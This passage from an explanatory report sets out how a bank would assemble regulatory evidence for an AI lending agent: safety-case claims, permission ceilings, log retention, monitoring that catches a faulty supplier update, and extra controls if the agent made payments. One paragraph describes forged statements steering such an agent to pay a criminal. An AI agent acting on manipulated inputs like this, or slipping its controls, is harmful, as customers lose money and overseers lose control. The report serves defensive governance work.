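The bank's file for the lending agent would contain seven claims, some with much stronger evidence than others. The bank could prove that the agent stays under its ceiling and that card lending continues without the model supplier. It could only partly prove that the agent decides well, uses no more personal data than it needs and leaves customers better off. As before, the bank's figures are invented, and the judgements about what a regulator would accept are inferred from existing rules and cases.

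### Safety cases and the nearest templates

Engineers in dangerous industries organise this kind of file as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. They maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI. An assurance case has the same structure but can also cover qualities such as fairness. The ICO's *Annexe 5* describes assurance cases for AI, but the ICO is reviewing that guidance after the change in data law.

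The argument consists of the reasons the evidence supports the claim and the assumptions those reasons depend on. Suppose a search of the card ledger finds no unapproved limit above £10,000. This proves that the agent kept to its ceiling only if every limit change is recorded in the ledger. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends making such assumptions explicit, which would also show an examiner where to look first.

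UK and EU financial rules do not require a safety case for a lending agent. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, has urged the Financial Stability Board to expect one for important AI systems, because the Board's draft practices describe controls but not how to verify that they worked. Published examples from lending are rare. The University of Tokyo's *Case07* (2022) analyses the risks of a loan-scoring system, but the bank's staff make the final decision in that case.

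The closest template for agents is a working draft. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a short signed document for each agent. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, the US bank supervisor. The document claims that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated types of action and under stated controls. It also contains:

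- pass-or-fail conditions, called floors, which a good average cannot offset;
- the source of each entry, such as a test result, a system setting or a manager's word;
- an expiry date, and a list of changes that end the claim sooner.

The bank might claim that its agent reliably decides requests for card limits up to £10,000 and refers doubtful cases to staff. The document would also list what the agent may not do, such as open accounts, move money or change its own permissions. One floor could require that no limit exceed £10,000 without a matching approval. A single exception would block the document, even if the agent got 99.9% of its decisions right. In the paper's two worked examples, the claim lasts for one month or until a material change.

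The paper's example loan agent waits for a person to approve each change to bank systems. The bank's agent doesn't, so it would rank at least one tier higher for autonomy. Adding an approval button would not be enough to lower its tier, because Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent by its approval logs. If those showed staff approving everything by reflex, the agent would stay in the higher tier.

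The template deliberately leaves out fairness, explanations and data governance, so it would support the bank's claim about limits and part of its claim about validation, but would cover very little of what the ICO wants to know.

### The seven claims

| Claim | Main evidence | Who would ask | Strength, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person is accountable | Statement of responsibilities, dated decisions, minutes with questions | FCA, PRA | Strong on who is responsible, but partial on whether that person has done enough |
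| Customers get good outcomes | Arrears, complaints and rechecked refusals, split by customer group | FCA | Weak at launch and partial after a year, because arrears appear slowly |
| The system was validated for this use | Independent tests of the whole agent, and a comparison after each update | PRA; in the EU, the banking supervisor | Partial, because the supplier's training data stays hidden and updates make results out of date |
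| It stays within limits | Permissions from the access system, attempts to break them, a search of the card ledger | PRA, FCA; the ICO for access to data | Strong on amounts, because ordinary code enforces them, but weak on what letters say |
| Refusals can be explained and contested | Logged figures, sample letters, results of customers' challenges | ICO, FCA | Partial, because the log shows how the agent read a document but not why |
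| Personal data use is justified | DPIA, and tests of how much data the agent needs | ICO | Partial, because tests find only the misuse that someone thought to look for |
| The service survives loss of the supplier | A morning of real requests without the language model | PRA, FCA; in the EU, the DORA supervisor | Strong for a short outage, but partial for one lasting weeks |

No regulator has graded a file like this, and the regulators might disagree with some of these ratings. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* describes an April 2026 workshop that the Alan Turing Institute organised with the FCA, attended by more than 30 people from banks, insurers and regulators. When asked where financial firms, regulators and academics would disagree most, participants chose what counts as sufficient evidence. Some also said that business teams often don't know what evidence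 to produce.

Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another. Hsu and colleagues' template therefore gives the whole document the rating of its weakest part. The same rule suits the bank's file, since testing a spending cap doesn't show how the agent handles health data.

### Where one document serves several regulators

The permissions list is the most widely useful document in the file. The PRA can use it to check restrictions on the agent, the ICO to see which personal data the agent can open, and the FCA to see what the agent can do without staff. The monthly recheck of 500 refusals is nearly as useful, because all three regulators can use its error rate.

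The validation report's conclusion about materiality is much harder to share. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 250 people a month who each wanted £2,000 more credit. Each month the bank fails to lend £500,000, which might have earned it £75,000 a year at 15% interest. A PRA supervisor could reasonably regard this as trivial for a large bank, because the PRA is mainly concerned with losses that could weaken the firm.

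The ICO would look first at the individuals affected. If the agent misread someone's savings as a loan, that person has a right to a correction, however rare the mistake is. The board's 0.5% error tolerance is useful evidence for the PRA, but it does not excuse any of the 250 errors under data protection law. The bank can use the same test results for both regulators but needs to write a separate assessment of harm for each.

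### How long should the bank keep the log?

The clearest conflict is over old records. An investigator would like to have all of them, and *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) recommends keeping complete evidence bundles, with the exact data sent to each tool, the transcripts of intermediate steps, the settings and even a copy of the model. But most of those bundles would contain payslips and bank statements, which the bank has to delete once it no longer needs them.

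A schedule with three periods could settle this:

- **Six years** for the decision record, which holds the figures used, the software versions, the result and any approval.
- **Eighteen months** for the full documents, so that staff can still investigate if a customer falls into arrears after a year.
- **Six years** for the full documents in a random sample of 500 requests a month, with names replaced by codes.

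After six years, the sample would contain 36,000 requests, or 1% of the total. That should be enough to show how the agent usually worked, though not to re-examine every old case. The bank would also need to suspend deletion for any requests involved in a complaint or an investigation. The schedule should give a reason for each period, and the senior manager and the data protection officer should both sign it, because each would otherwise have grounds to object later. The ICO could still find 18 months too long, but it could examine the bank's reasons.

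A lender usually can't keep a copy of a model that its supplier hosts. The paper proposes delegating less to such a model or running one locally instead.

### A supplier's update goes wrong

Suppose the supplier changes the language model without notice, and the new version often mistakes regular savings for loan repayments. Wrongful refusals rise from 250 to 1,000 a month (from 0.5% to 2% of 50,000 requests), which is 25 more each day. The table assumes that the old version would have approved these extra customers.

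| Record | What it would show | How soon | Extra wrongful refusals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions compared on 2,000 saved requests | About 30 approvals become refusals | Before release, if the supplier gives notice | 0 |
| The same 300 test requests every night | Four or five approvals become refusals | The next morning | About 25 |
| Staff recheck of random refusals, counted weekly | About seven errors a week instead of two | After a week | About 175 |
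| Customers' requests for a review | About 30 more a month | After several weeks | 750 or more |
| Weekly approval rate | A fall from 60% to 58.5% | Never, if the alert needs a change of three points | No limit |
| Arrears | Nothing, because refused customers have no new debt | Never | No limit |

The nightly test is the fastest of these checks, but it works only if some of the 300 requests include regular savings. The staff recheck is slower but more dependable because it uses a random sample of real refusals. An alert set at one percentage point would also have caught the fall in approvals, but it would have raised more false alarms.

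Participants at the Turing workshop thought it especially hard to show credibly that monitoring would detect a harmful failure in time. The bank could make some progress by drawing up a table like this before launch for each failure it fears. *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026), from Jersey's financial regulator, the JFSC, offers two suitable scenarios: an outage at an AI supplier and a biased credit model.

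Suppose the recheck finds the problem after a week. Staff tell the head of cards, who requires a review before the agent refuses anyone. The bank can use the model versions in the log to list the roughly 3,700 refusals since the update. If the old version is still available, rerunning those requests on it would show which answers changed. The bank should then correct the wrong decisions, write to the customers and compensate anyone who lost money.

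Several authorities might need to know:

- **The FCA.** Firms must disclose anything of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice. The rule contains no number, but it would be prudent to report a fault that harmed 175 customers in a week.
- **The PRA.** It has a similar rule. The bank has lost little money, so the PRA would probably care more that a supplier could change an important model unnoticed.
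- **The ICO.** The 72-hour deadline applies to security failures that put people at risk, such as sending a statement to the wrong person. Misreading a statement is probably not a security failure, although the bank must still correct the data.
- **The subsidiary's supervisor.** With 10,000 monthly requests, the subsidiary would have about 200 wrongful refusals a month. The service stayed up and only 2% of applicants suffered, so this is probably not a major incident under DORA. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the provider might have to report it as a serious incident if the refusals amounted to unlawful discrimination.

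The head of cards would be in a fairly good position if the file showed they had asked the supplier for fixed versions, ordered the weekly recheck and acted on the day they saw the result. Missing the fault for a week would not by itself show a failure to take reasonable steps. Even the badly chosen three-point alert might be defensible if a note from the time explained the choice, because the FCA says it does not judge with hindsight.

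The same manager would be in serious difficulty if the recheck results had sat unread for three months while the bank wrongly refused another 2,250 people. A supplier's letter promising that updates were safe would not help much. The manager's position would be worse if there had been a similar fault in an earlier update, because the manager would have known about the risk.

### If the agent could move money

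Suppose the agent can also use a customer's new credit to pay off a card at another lender. According to Albu, the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and take actions such as moving money or arranging borrowing. The lending agent already comes close to arranging borrowing. Letting it make payments too would weaken several parts of the file.

The error rate would no longer be acceptable if the agent made payments. If it made 10,000 payments a month averaging £3,000, a 0.5% error rate would mean it sent 50 payments, worth £150,000, to the wrong place or in the wrong amount. The weekly recheck would find these mistakes after the money had gone. Hsu and colleagues class moving funds as irreversible, and in their example of an agent that handles payment problems, the bank prohibits the agent from moving money.

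The £10,000 ceiling would not be enough either, because it limits how much the customer can borrow but not who receives the money. A forged statement with a false account number could lead the agent to send £3,000 to a criminal without breaching any existing limit. The bank would need a list of permitted lenders, a check that the card belongs to the customer, and caps on each payment and each day's total. Singapore's financial regulator and its industry partners published a model for such controls in July 2026. Hsu and colleagues describe it as checking an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action.

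The log would also have to cover more. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what an investigator would need to reconstruct, including what the agent understood the instruction to mean and why it chose the recipient. The current log records what the agent did with a credit request, which does not prove that the customer authorised a payment. It is also unclear who would bear some of the losses. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, told regulators it was still uncertain how existing liability principles apply to agents.

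The bank could avoid much of this by letting the agent prepare the payment and asking the customer to confirm the recipient and amount in the bank's app. The customer would then have agreed to each payment, and could notice a wrong account before any money left. The bank would still need to validate the new function, update the DPIA and repeat its supplier-loss drill with payments in progress.
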